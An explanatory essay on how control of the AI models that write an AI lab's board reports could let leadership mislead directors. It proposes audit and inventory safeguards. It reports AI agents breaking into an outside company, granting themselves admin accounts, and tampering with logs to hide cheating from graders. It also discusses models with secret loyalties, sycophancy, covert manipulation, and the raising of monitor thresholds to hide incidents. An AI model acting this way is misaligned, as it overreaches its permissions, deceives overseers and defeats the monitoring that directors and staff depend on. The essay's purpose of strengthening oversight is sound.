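# Chief executive control of the AI systems that write an AI lab's board reports

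## How an AI lab's board gets its information

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its owners or, at a nonprofit, its mission. The board of an AI lab, a company that builds advanced AI models, oversees a business whose products few outsiders can evaluate. Directors get most of their facts from leadership, meaning the chief executive and the senior managers who answer to him or her. AI models can now do much of the counting, analysing and summarising behind the reports that leadership sends them. Whoever controls the models could slant the board's view of the company, by consistently tilting what reports include, omit or stress in favour of someone's interest, without asking any employee to lie. This corporate governance problem is new and, so far, mostly theoretical.

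### Why directors depend on the people they oversee

Managers run a company, and its board oversees them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026 that directors oversee the officers and employees, and that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of the work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was speaking of nonprofits, as an expert witness paid $1,500 an hour by Elon Musk's side in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but the description fits most companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) gives a similar list for startups funded by venture capital: the board hires and fires senior managers, approves pay and budgets, and advises on long-term strategy. Investors normally take some of the seats.

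Directors who are not managers nearly always have other work. OpenAI added three such people to its board after a leadership crisis in 2023. Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and also sat on the board of Shopify. Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, held three other directorships. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, sat on Pfizer's board. Companies choose such people deliberately, because a director who earns a living elsewhere risks less by voting against the chief executive, and one who has run something large has a fair chance of recognising an evasive answer. But someone who attends a handful of meetings a year does not have time to read activity logs, sit through a model's safety tests or follow a dispute between engineers. Full-time directors would have the time, but working inside the company every day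 would soon involve them in the decisions that the board is there to judge.

Directors rely on the board pack, the bundle of papers that management sends out before a meeting, and on what managers tell them in the room. The chief executive, the person they most need to evaluate, runs the organisation that prepares this evidence. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how this applies to the release of new models at OpenAI. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, though a committee of the controlling nonprofit has authority to halt it. A director who asks whether a release was sound is therefore asking the chief executive's staff about the chief executive's own decision. Outsiders can offer little help. Ellen Aprill,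 a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law makes companies disclose so little.

### Monitoring results, analyses and summaries

Models can produce three kinds of material for a board pack, and slant works differently in each. A monitoring result is a count or list of events, such as how many times in a quarter the company's own AI systems tried to get round a restriction. It can come from a monitoring model, which reads the activity of other AI systems or of staff and flags what looks wrong. An analysis is a judgement about what evidence means, such as how dangerous a new model is or whether it has crossed a line in the company's safety policy. A summary condenses the results and analyses for the board pack, usually in a page or less. A report-writing model is an AI model that writes the analyses or summaries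 for directors.

In a hypothetical quarter, a monitoring model flags 40 attempts by AI systems to get past a restriction. The model flags an event when its score reaches a threshold that somebody has set. A slightly higher threshold would reduce the 40 flags to 12. A director who reads "12" would have nothing to compare it with, because the other 28 events are scattered through activity records that no director will open.

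If the count instead stays at 40, an analysis could class 35 of the cases as harmless side effects of testing. That may be right, and the classification can at least be disputed, because a second expert could review the same 40 cases and disagree.

A board summary can also mislead when the incident count and the analysis are accurate. It might mention "a small number of incidents, all contained" in a paragraph below the revenue forecast, and every word of that could be defended. Of the monitoring, the analysis and the summary, the summary is the easiest to check, because a director who asked for the analysis would see the difference within minutes. It is probably also the easiest to slant. The summary draws on the analysis, which draws on the monitoring, so a fault in the monitoring affects both, even if the people who wrote them were honest.

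### OpenAI in 2023 and the testimony of 2026

In the dispute that best shows how a lab's board can lose confidence in its information, the complaints were about what people told one another, not about AI-made reports. This makes the case a useful baseline.

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It said that "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job, according to the statement quoted by Fan and Nguyen. On 20 November nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman and Brockman came back and the board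 resigned. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, under a new board of three that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

In the spring of 2026, former OpenAI directors testified about what they believed the board had not been told. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in 2018, had sued the company, Altman and Brockman for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the trial in Oakland examined the events of 2023 in detail. Toner testified in a video deposition that the board learned of the launch of ChatGPT from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board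 had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony carries more weight alongside Toner's than it would alone.

McCauley said OpenAI's structure could work only if its leadership kept the board informed. By late 2023, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." According to The Mendocino Voice, she also listed resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff among the board's concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner attributed the dismissal not to a single cause but to "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

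Sutskever was both a director and a manager, and he supplied much of the material. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he wrote the resulting 52-page document at the board's request. Within days, he regretted his part in the dismissal and signed the letter for Altman's return, which he said he did to keep the company from being destroyed.

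Altman denied the charge on the stand, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. He blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board, which hired it in December 2023. The firm went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also faulted the directors for moving fast, without a full inquiry and without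 giving Altman a chance to answer. The findings should be read knowing that the new board commissioned the review and that the published summary does not state whether Altman had misled the old board.

The trial did not settle that either. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, and Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026). Several former directors have sworn that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, he has sworn that he did not try to deceive them, and no court has decided between the two accounts. A ruling on the merits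 might not have settled the matter, because the claims concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

The old board came to doubt its information because people spoke up. Toner described Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns as a starting point for the decision. Colleagues inside the company also compared what they had been told. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing", as quoted in the news digest Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Murati is the more persuasive witness here because she had wanted Altman to stay. She could check his claim in one conversation because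 a second person knew the facts.

### What changes when a model does the work

Leadership needs the cooperation of several people to slant a regular incident report that staff prepare by hand. An engineer might count the events, a safety researcher assess them, a manager edit the text, a lawyer read it and an assistant put it into the board pack. To report 40 incidents as 12, the chief executive would need the help of at least the engineer and the researcher, and would have to hope that nobody later in the process compared the draft with the final version. Any of these people may object, resign, call a director or keep a copy, and leadership would need their cooperation again the next quarter.

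When a model writes the report, one or two people may be enough to produce the same result. Someone with the right access could rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a user's request. Or an engineer could fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The editor, the lawyer and the assistant would then pass on a slanted report in good faith. The change affects every report until somebody reverses it, so nobody has to be asked again. It would take experiments to find out whether ordinary testing catches such a change.

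The number of people in on the scheme could greatly affect its chance of surviving. Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or talking in any quarter, independently of the others (the figure is made up). With six people over eight quarterly reports there are 48 such chances, so the scheme survives with probability 0.98 to the power of 48, or about 38 per cent. With two people the probability is about 72 per cent, and with one it is about 85 per cent.

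That sum is weakest in assuming that staff decide independently whether to speak up. Staff who fear for their jobs, or who admire the same founder, tend to stay quiet together, and six people who would all stay quiet for the same reason protect a board hardly better than one. McCauley's evidence points this way. She said the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" dishonest behaviour. Sutskever had been thinking of acting for at least a year before he did. Models would remove a real human check, but that check was slow at OpenAI.

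A chief executive can keep a board uninformed without a conspiracy or a model, simply by not mentioning things. By the directors' account, this is how the board was kept in the dark about the ChatGPT launch. But a board that has had this happen once will ask for regular reports on a fixed schedule, and a missing report is hard to overlook. Leadership then has to send either true figures or false ones. Control of the model that writes the reports matters most at that point, because it weakens the safeguard a sensible board would choose.

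After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline helps only if someone outside a scheme to mislead the board, or an uneasy participant in it, notices something to report. Fewer people can notice when the scheme works by altering the AI model that writes the board's reports.

Models can also help the board, depending on who can change them. A prompt or a fine-tuned model could survive as evidence where a private conversation would not, provided that someone other than leadership keeps copies. A model controlled by the board could also read company records directly, which would make directors somewhat less dependent on managers.

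Neither the reported testimony from the Musk trial nor OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contains a documented case or an allegation of a chief executive altering a model to mislead a board. The case for guarding against it rests on inference from how companies and models work. The lack of a known example is only mildly reassuring, because directors would receive normal-looking reports if such an alteration succeeded.

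## Finding out which board reports are made by models, and who can change them

Directors can have one figure traced back to its source to learn whether anyone could slant their reports. A board committee made up of directors who are not managers should choose the figure. A good choice is one that would embarrass leadership if it were much higher, such as how many times in a quarter the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke a rule. The tracing can be done by an outside assessor or by internal audit, the company team that checks controls and reports to the board rather than to management. The engineers who run each step should show it working on a screen, because a slide about the process would only give directors another summary.

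For each step, the assessor asks who can change it, what trace a change leaves, and what innocent reason someone could give for the change. Honest teams make nearly all the changes that a dishonest one would make, so a reasonable-sounding explanation is only weak evidence that a change was honest. At this stage the committee only wants to know who could do what, and it can ask without suspecting anybody.

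### From the page back to the raw records

Tracing a report starts with the finished page and whoever edited it last, often someone in the legal team or the chief executive's office. Anyone with editing rights can drop a sentence. The version history will show the cut unless the editor pasted the text into a new file. The usual reason for a cut is that the paper was too long, and that is usually true. People also make mistakes at this stage. In February 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, issued a risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed one section and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the report with the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, does not include this criticism.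 The mistake was small, but a reader who had only the summary could not have found it.

Some directors now have an AI tool condense the board pack for them after the final edit. *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, treats any tool that frames what directors read as part of the board's reporting system, which needs approved tools, defined controls and periodic review. Goodwin also advises boards to stay on platforms that the company controls and to avoid consumer chatbots, which is sound advice about confidentiality for most companies. At an AI lab, however, leadership would then be running the tool that summarises its own papers, so the trace should include that tool.

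Staff may have generated several drafts of a report and picked one. A report-writing model usually words a report differently each time it runs. If it gives a serious incident a prominent place in four drafts out of five, five runs give a 67 per cent chance of at least one draft that plays the incident down, and ten runs give an 89 per cent chance. Whoever operates the tool can select a draft this way without changing the model, its instructions or its data, so inspecting all three would reveal nothing wrong. The rejected drafts are the only trace, and there could be a legitimate reason for their absence, since Goodwin recommends that boards delete AI-generated material on a fixed schedule.

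Only someone with access to the training systems can change the weights of the model that writes the reports, and doing so leaves a training record and a new model file. The change could be explained as an upgrade, since labs upgrade their models every few months. Anyone with access to the tool's settings can edit the system prompt in a minute. If the settings page has no change history, the edit leaves no trace, and "keep it short and concentrate on material risks" is a normal instruction to add.

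Such instructions can have large effects. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes later, preliminary experiments on how readily OpenAI's models attack computer systems outside their task. This tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. The experiments tested what agents do, not what they write, and changed the software along with the prompt, so they don't show how far a prompt could slant a board paper.

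Before anyone can write about incidents, a model or a person has to decide which events count. The grading instructions define an incident and its degrees of seriousness. Anthropic (2026) produces some of the measures in its Economic Index, a public series on how people use Claude, by asking Claude set questions about transcripts, such as how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded. With this method, the wording of the question defines the measure. If a safety team changes "tried to get round a restriction" to "got round a restriction", every failed attempt drops out of the count. The team can say it was clarifying an ambiguous rule, and comparing the old and new wording will show the change if somebody kept the old one.

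The choice of what to measure can matter more than the wording. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day for the second quarter of 2026, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would with no AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. These figures measure different things and can all be right, but a board that received only one would have a very different picture from a board that received another.

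The monitoring model's flagging threshold, set earlier in the process, may be a single number in a settings file that the team running the monitor can change in seconds. The file's history should show who changed it and when. Often the team changed it for an innocent reason, which is that the monitor raised too many false alarms. This case deserves its own worked example because the resulting drop in flags looks so much like progress.

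The monitoring model reads only the data that someone's query retrieves. A data analyst decides which dates and platforms to include and which sessions to leave out as tests or duplicates, and the saved query shows those choices. Someone also has to choose any sample. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic used data from a single week, 13 to 20 July, to calculate that 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. One week is reasonable for a first measurement, but a director who received the figure should still ask who picked the week and whether another would give a similar result.

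At the start of the chain, engineers and the managers who control their budgets decide which records to collect. Gaps at this stage are the hardest to see from the board pack, because an unrecorded session leaves nothing to compare. The assessor needs a separate list of every platform where agents run, perhaps from the finance team that pays for the computing, to compare with the list of platforms the monitor covers. Any difference is probably due to cost. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on directors' duties, notes that full monitoring is expensive and that companies may switch off permanent logs to make their systems run faster.

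OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning more closely in internal coding than in research workloads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a research evaluation, so a quarterly count drawn from the coding monitor could have been accurate and still have left them out. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even so, the list of who could change a raw record has to include the AI systems that the record is about.

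### How far labs already measure themselves with their own models

Labs already use their own models for much of this chain. The clearest case is Anthropic's September 2026 figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that the model can do most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models did the rating, as the company acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

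Using Claude to rate the work records is practical, since people could not read so many every month. But a new version of Claude that applied the term "leads" more loosely would raise the index even if the work stayed the same. It is also unclear whether anyone would want the number to be higher or lower, since a high figure could impress the investors Anthropic is courting before its stock-market debut but could also alarm regulators. A director should therefore ask to see one month's records rated by both the old and the new model whenever the company changes the rater.

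Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that people see very little of the raw material. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. One monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system scans the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated review, which passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to staff to read. Infobae puts the flagging rate at one to two records per thousand. If that rate and the weekly total count the same thing, the system scans between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and a person reads one in a million or fewer.

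A board that received a figure based on those 50 cases would depend on two layers of models to have picked the right ones. The board should also find out what determines the number. If 50 is how many cases staff have time to read, the count will be the same however well or badly the agents behaved that week. Anthropic judges its oversight by coverage, speed and the rate of escalation, but a monitor could do well on coverage and speed while missing most of what matters. A low escalation rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor is poor at catching misbehavior.

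OpenAI is moving the same way. After the Hugging Face attack it set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model is connected to tools. The monitors check the models' reasoning and actions for deception, cheating, sabotage and data theft. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI tested its own system on its own records. The Safety and Security Committee of its controlling foundation's board, which OpenAI says provides independent oversight of its safety practices, would be well placed to ask for a demonstration.

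Neither company wrote these documents as board papers, and publishing a figure does not prove that directors receive it. Still, it would be odd for a company to publish a number about its own safety that its board had never seen.

Some published work allows a check on figures made by models. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model classified about 400,000 coding sessions from their transcripts. The researchers compared its labels with data that the software had recorded automatically, so they would have noticed any large disagreement. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as the index, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An inventory should record whether a model-made figure has either kind of independent check.

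A committee could also require every paper it receives to include a line disclosing which parts a model wrote, graded or reviewed. Kwa, a METR researcher, included such a line in an online analysis of Anthropic's productivity: "the math was checked by Claude but not a second human". The requirement should also cover risk reports and system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with new models, when management brings them to the board.

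### How a stricter threshold can look like an improvement

Suppose a lab's agents run 200,000 sessions in a quarter, and 400 of them contain a real incident. Staff read every session the monitoring model flags, throw out the false alarms and report the rest to the board. The next quarter is identical, except that the monitoring team has raised the threshold for flagging a session.

| | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
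|---|---|---|
| Real incidents flagged and reported | 320 | 180 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 300 |
| Sessions that staff must read | 2,320 | 480 |
| Share of flags that are real (precision) | 14% | 38% |
| Share of real incidents flagged (recall) | 80% | 45% |
| Real incidents missed | 80 | 220 |

The agents behaved exactly as they had before, and the company now misses more than half of the real incidents. Management could still truthfully tell the board that reported incidents fell by 44 per cent, the monitor's precision rose from 14 to 38 per cent and the review team's workload fell by 79 per cent, figures that most directors would welcome.

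A real company could not fill in the last two rows with certainty, because they depend on the total of 400, which we know only because the example is invented. The company sees what its monitor flags, and it can estimate the rest only by reading a sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag.

The change might be honest, and even right. If each flagged session takes 15 minutes to read, staff spend 580 hours a quarter on review under the old threshold and 120 under the stricter one. Reviewers who spend six days in seven on false alarms may start to skim, and an alert is useless if nobody acts on it. On 26 June, agents at OpenAI created administrator accounts for themselves on an internal service. A cybersecurity tool raised an alert the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to OpenAI's timeline, responders opened a security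 incident on 5 July, while restoring that service after it had failed. A board should therefore see the number of alerts and what happened to them, as well as the number of confirmed incidents.

The simplest protection is to run both thresholds over the same quarter's records. The board would see 320 and 180 for the same sessions and would know that the change in threshold caused the whole fall. Similarly, when a company changes an accounting policy, its accountants restate the previous year's figures on the new basis.

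Better detection causes the opposite problem, because an improved monitor will find more incidents even if the agents are no worse. When OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after the attack, for example, it used methods it had improved with hindsight to catch the behaviour in question. A board that treats every rise in incidents as a failure gives its managers a reason not to improve a weak monitor.

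### The one-page inventory

The committee should ask management for one page on each important figure or judgement in the board pack. These invented entries continue the example of the 180 incidents.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Figure | 180 agent incidents this quarter |
| Records collected | 200,000 sessions on the coding and research platforms; no records from one contractor's system |
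| Records retrieved | Saved query; the data team last edited it in May |
| Monitoring model | Version 7; the head of monitoring raised the threshold on 12 August to cut false alarms |
| Same records at the old threshold | 320 incidents |
| Grading | Staff read all 480 flagged sessions; no change to the instructions |
| Report-writing model | The company's latest internal model; two upgrades this quarter |
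| System prompt | Six people can edit it; no change history |
| Drafts | Four; staff kept one |
| Final edit | The chief of staff cut a paragraph about the threshold |
| Independent check | None |
| Withheld from directors | Names of affected customers |

The chief of staff may have cut that paragraph for length. Directors who have the page can ask about the cut and see that it removed the one fact that explains the fall from 320 to 180. The lack of a change history for the prompt is a more lasting weakness, because nobody could show later what the model's instructions had been. Recording every change to every step is a separate job, and leadership should not keep those records.

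The line for withheld material follows the example of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. Directors have a stronger claim than the public to see such material, but they need a list of what is missing before they can ask for it.

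Management will fill in the inventory, so it could be wrong or incomplete. Each quarter the committee should pick one line of one page, without notice, and have the assessor trace it on the live system. If management does not know an answer, it should leave the line blank, and the committee should start with the blanks.

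## How a quietly altered model could mislead directors

Even if an inventory showed the committee that six people can edit the report-writing model's instructions and that others can retrain it, the committee would still not know what those people could achieve or whether a director would notice. A model can come to favour its controller through written instructions, fine-tuning towards a favourable tone, or a hidden objective, which is a goal trained into the model that it pursues without disclosing it. Companies have already released models with faults in their instructions or tone, but the public evidence on deliberately hidden objectives comes from experiments.

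### Instructions, tone and hidden objectives

A written instruction is the easiest change to make and to prove. If a system prompt told the model to leave out incidents, anyone with a copy could show it to the board. An instruction to concentrate on material risks would be harder to prove improper, because directors would have to argue about what "material risks" was meant to include.

Fine-tuning can make a model favor executives without leaving a sentence that tells it to. Engineers give the model examples to copy, or reward the answers they prefer, and the preference spreads through the weights. An investigator would have to study the training examples, or compare many of the model's reports with another model's. The bias can also arise by accident. If a team trained a model on the past board papers that executives had liked best, the model would learn to write what executives like, and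 everyone involved could truthfully say they were aiming for clarity.

A model with a hidden objective works out for itself what would help a particular person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, calls this a secret loyalty and gives an executive at an AI company as one example of who might benefit. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by Forethought, which researches such risks, says these loyalties vary in how widely they operate and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Some operate only on a single fixed trigger, and others in any situation the model considers relevant. To slant board papers, a model would need only a narrow trigger, since a board paper is easy to recognise, but it would need a good deal of judgement about what to omit. That judgement would let it handle an embarrassing event that nobody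 had foreseen in training. Kwon and colleagues say that people can already train simple versions into open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that auditors who can only question the model from outside fail to detect them.

### From coups to boardrooms

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest argument about AI that serves a company's leaders, though it concerns the seizure of a state, a far larger matter than a board report. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that a leader who wants to remove the checks on his power currently needs many helpers, so he has to offer them justifications they can accept. Capable AI systems could replace the helpers and follow his instructions "with far fewer qualms".

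The three researchers distinguish AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders from AI that is secretly loyal to them. They also warn about a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. Open loyalty can be lawful. Davidson gave the example of military robots, which the law might allow a government to program to obey the head of state. Similarly, it is normal for company software to follow management's instructions. A report-writing model could therefore favour the chief executive because its settings openly list the chief executive's office as its user.

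Davidson also said that a plotter could succeed with only 10 per cent of systems secretly loyal, if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis. In a company, a single secretly loyal model that writes the board's summary could be enough to mislead directors, even if the company's other models were honest.

The comparison with a coup is weaker in one respect, because people who seize a state may put themselves beyond the reach of its courts, whereas a chief executive who deceives a board still has to fear dismissal, lawsuits and prosecution. But a coup would require AI systems able to replace officials and soldiers, while current models can already slant a two-page summary.

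Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers write rules against assisting a power grab into their models' specifications and audit the models for secret loyalties. They also want security strong enough to stop anyone tampering with a model or using a version without safeguards, and they want developers to share AI capabilities, and information about them, with several independent parties. A board committee could ask for each of these on a smaller scale. But the recommendations are addressed to developers, so at an AI lab the leadership that the board is trying to check would be responsible for carrying them out.

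### Grok and GPT-4o

The closest public example of an instruction that favoured a chief executive comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who asked it about misinformation found that its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this and said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. The company reversed it. Nothing public shows that Musk asked for the change. Users could find the instruction because Grok would reveal its system prompt.

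On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed the same day. The next day, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

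Grok 4 showed a different fault in July 2025. Users who asked it about contentious subjects saw it search for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model, having no opinions of its own, had looked for what the company or Musk might have said in order to align with them. Kwon and colleagues appear to refer to this case when they mention a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views. If xAI's account is right, the model favoured its owner's views although nobody had told it to.

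On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt on 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day. It later explained that it had changed the training in several ways at once, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had no test for flattery that could have blocked the release.

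Huge numbers of people used these products, and they exposed each of these faults within days or sooner. The faults were also easy to catch, such as a chatbot bringing up South Africa in a conversation about baseball. Such cases are poor evidence of how many subtler changes nobody has noticed.

### How far a summary can move its readers

Models can slant a summary without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of models on summarising and fact-checking. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.42 per cent of cases, and 10.12 per cent gave too much weight to its opening. Most of the models were small or already old, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so current models probably do better. Because of the bias towards openings, whoever decides the order of a long incident analysis may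 affect the summary directors read without changing the model.

The drift did not consistently favour anyone. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), summaries of product reviews mostly moved from positive to neutral, while summaries of news interviews moved in both directions between negative and neutral. Only about 1 to 2 per cent of the review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one.

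To test how such changes affect readers, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes in framing and recruited 70 people to read either the original reviews or the summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for readers of the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62 per cent, although the university calls it "32% more likely". The experiment shows what a badly skewed summary can do, but most of the summaries were not that skewed.

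Hotel reviews offer a less reassuring example, because there the drift went in one direction. Quan and Shen's *Soft Deception by Design* finds that AI summaries of hotel reviews are more positive than the reviews themselves, with the largest gaps for lower-rated hotels and hotels with few reviews. In *Information Disclosure and AI*, a set of slides on the study, a discussant puts the sample at 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and asks whether the result would hold under other measures of sentiment. If it does, directors might have to worry that a careless summariser would exaggerate the results of a bad quarter more than those of a good one.

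Managers may also get agreement from a model without asking for it. The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair". Managers are usually the ones using a model to draft board papers, so this tendency would favour management even if nobody had altered the model.

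In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately slanted summaries. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or, for a control group, no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes toward their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 60th percentile. Effects on people's intentions and policy support were smaller, and for summaries that stressed benefits they were too small to distinguish from zero. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle.

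*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported that an opinionated writing assistant could shift its users' views. In a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people received biased AI suggestions while they wrote about issues such as the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The study's preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covers 2,582 participants and reports that the same suggestions had less influence as static text. Directors read board reports as static text, so the effect on them would probably be smaller than half a point.

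The largest effects came from conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical choices with an AI assistant. Some used a neutral assistant that aimed only to help, while others used one instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option. In financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative assistant and 28.3 per cent with the neutral one (the abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8). Giving the manipulative assistant a set of psychological tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched. Most people found the manipulative assistant helpful, with or without those tactics.

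A slanted report might also contain falsehoods, which are easier to check than omissions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses conversations in which people or models argued for an assigned answer. The models made false statements in 51 per cent of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37 per cent. Persuaders misled without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, which is encouraging for a board that checks facts. But those persuaders often had to defend a wrong answer to a factual question, whereas a board summary can mislead by leaving out an incident. The people and models judging the conversations also agreed least about misleading statements.

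### Directors as readers

None of these experiments studied company directors. Most of the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and many were judging subjects on which they already had opinions. Directors have legal duties, can ask questions, and discuss what they read with colleagues who may have noticed something they missed, all of which should make them harder to mislead. But few directors have a prior opinion about how many times an AI agent is likely to have broken a rule last quarter, which could make them easier to mislead on such subjects.

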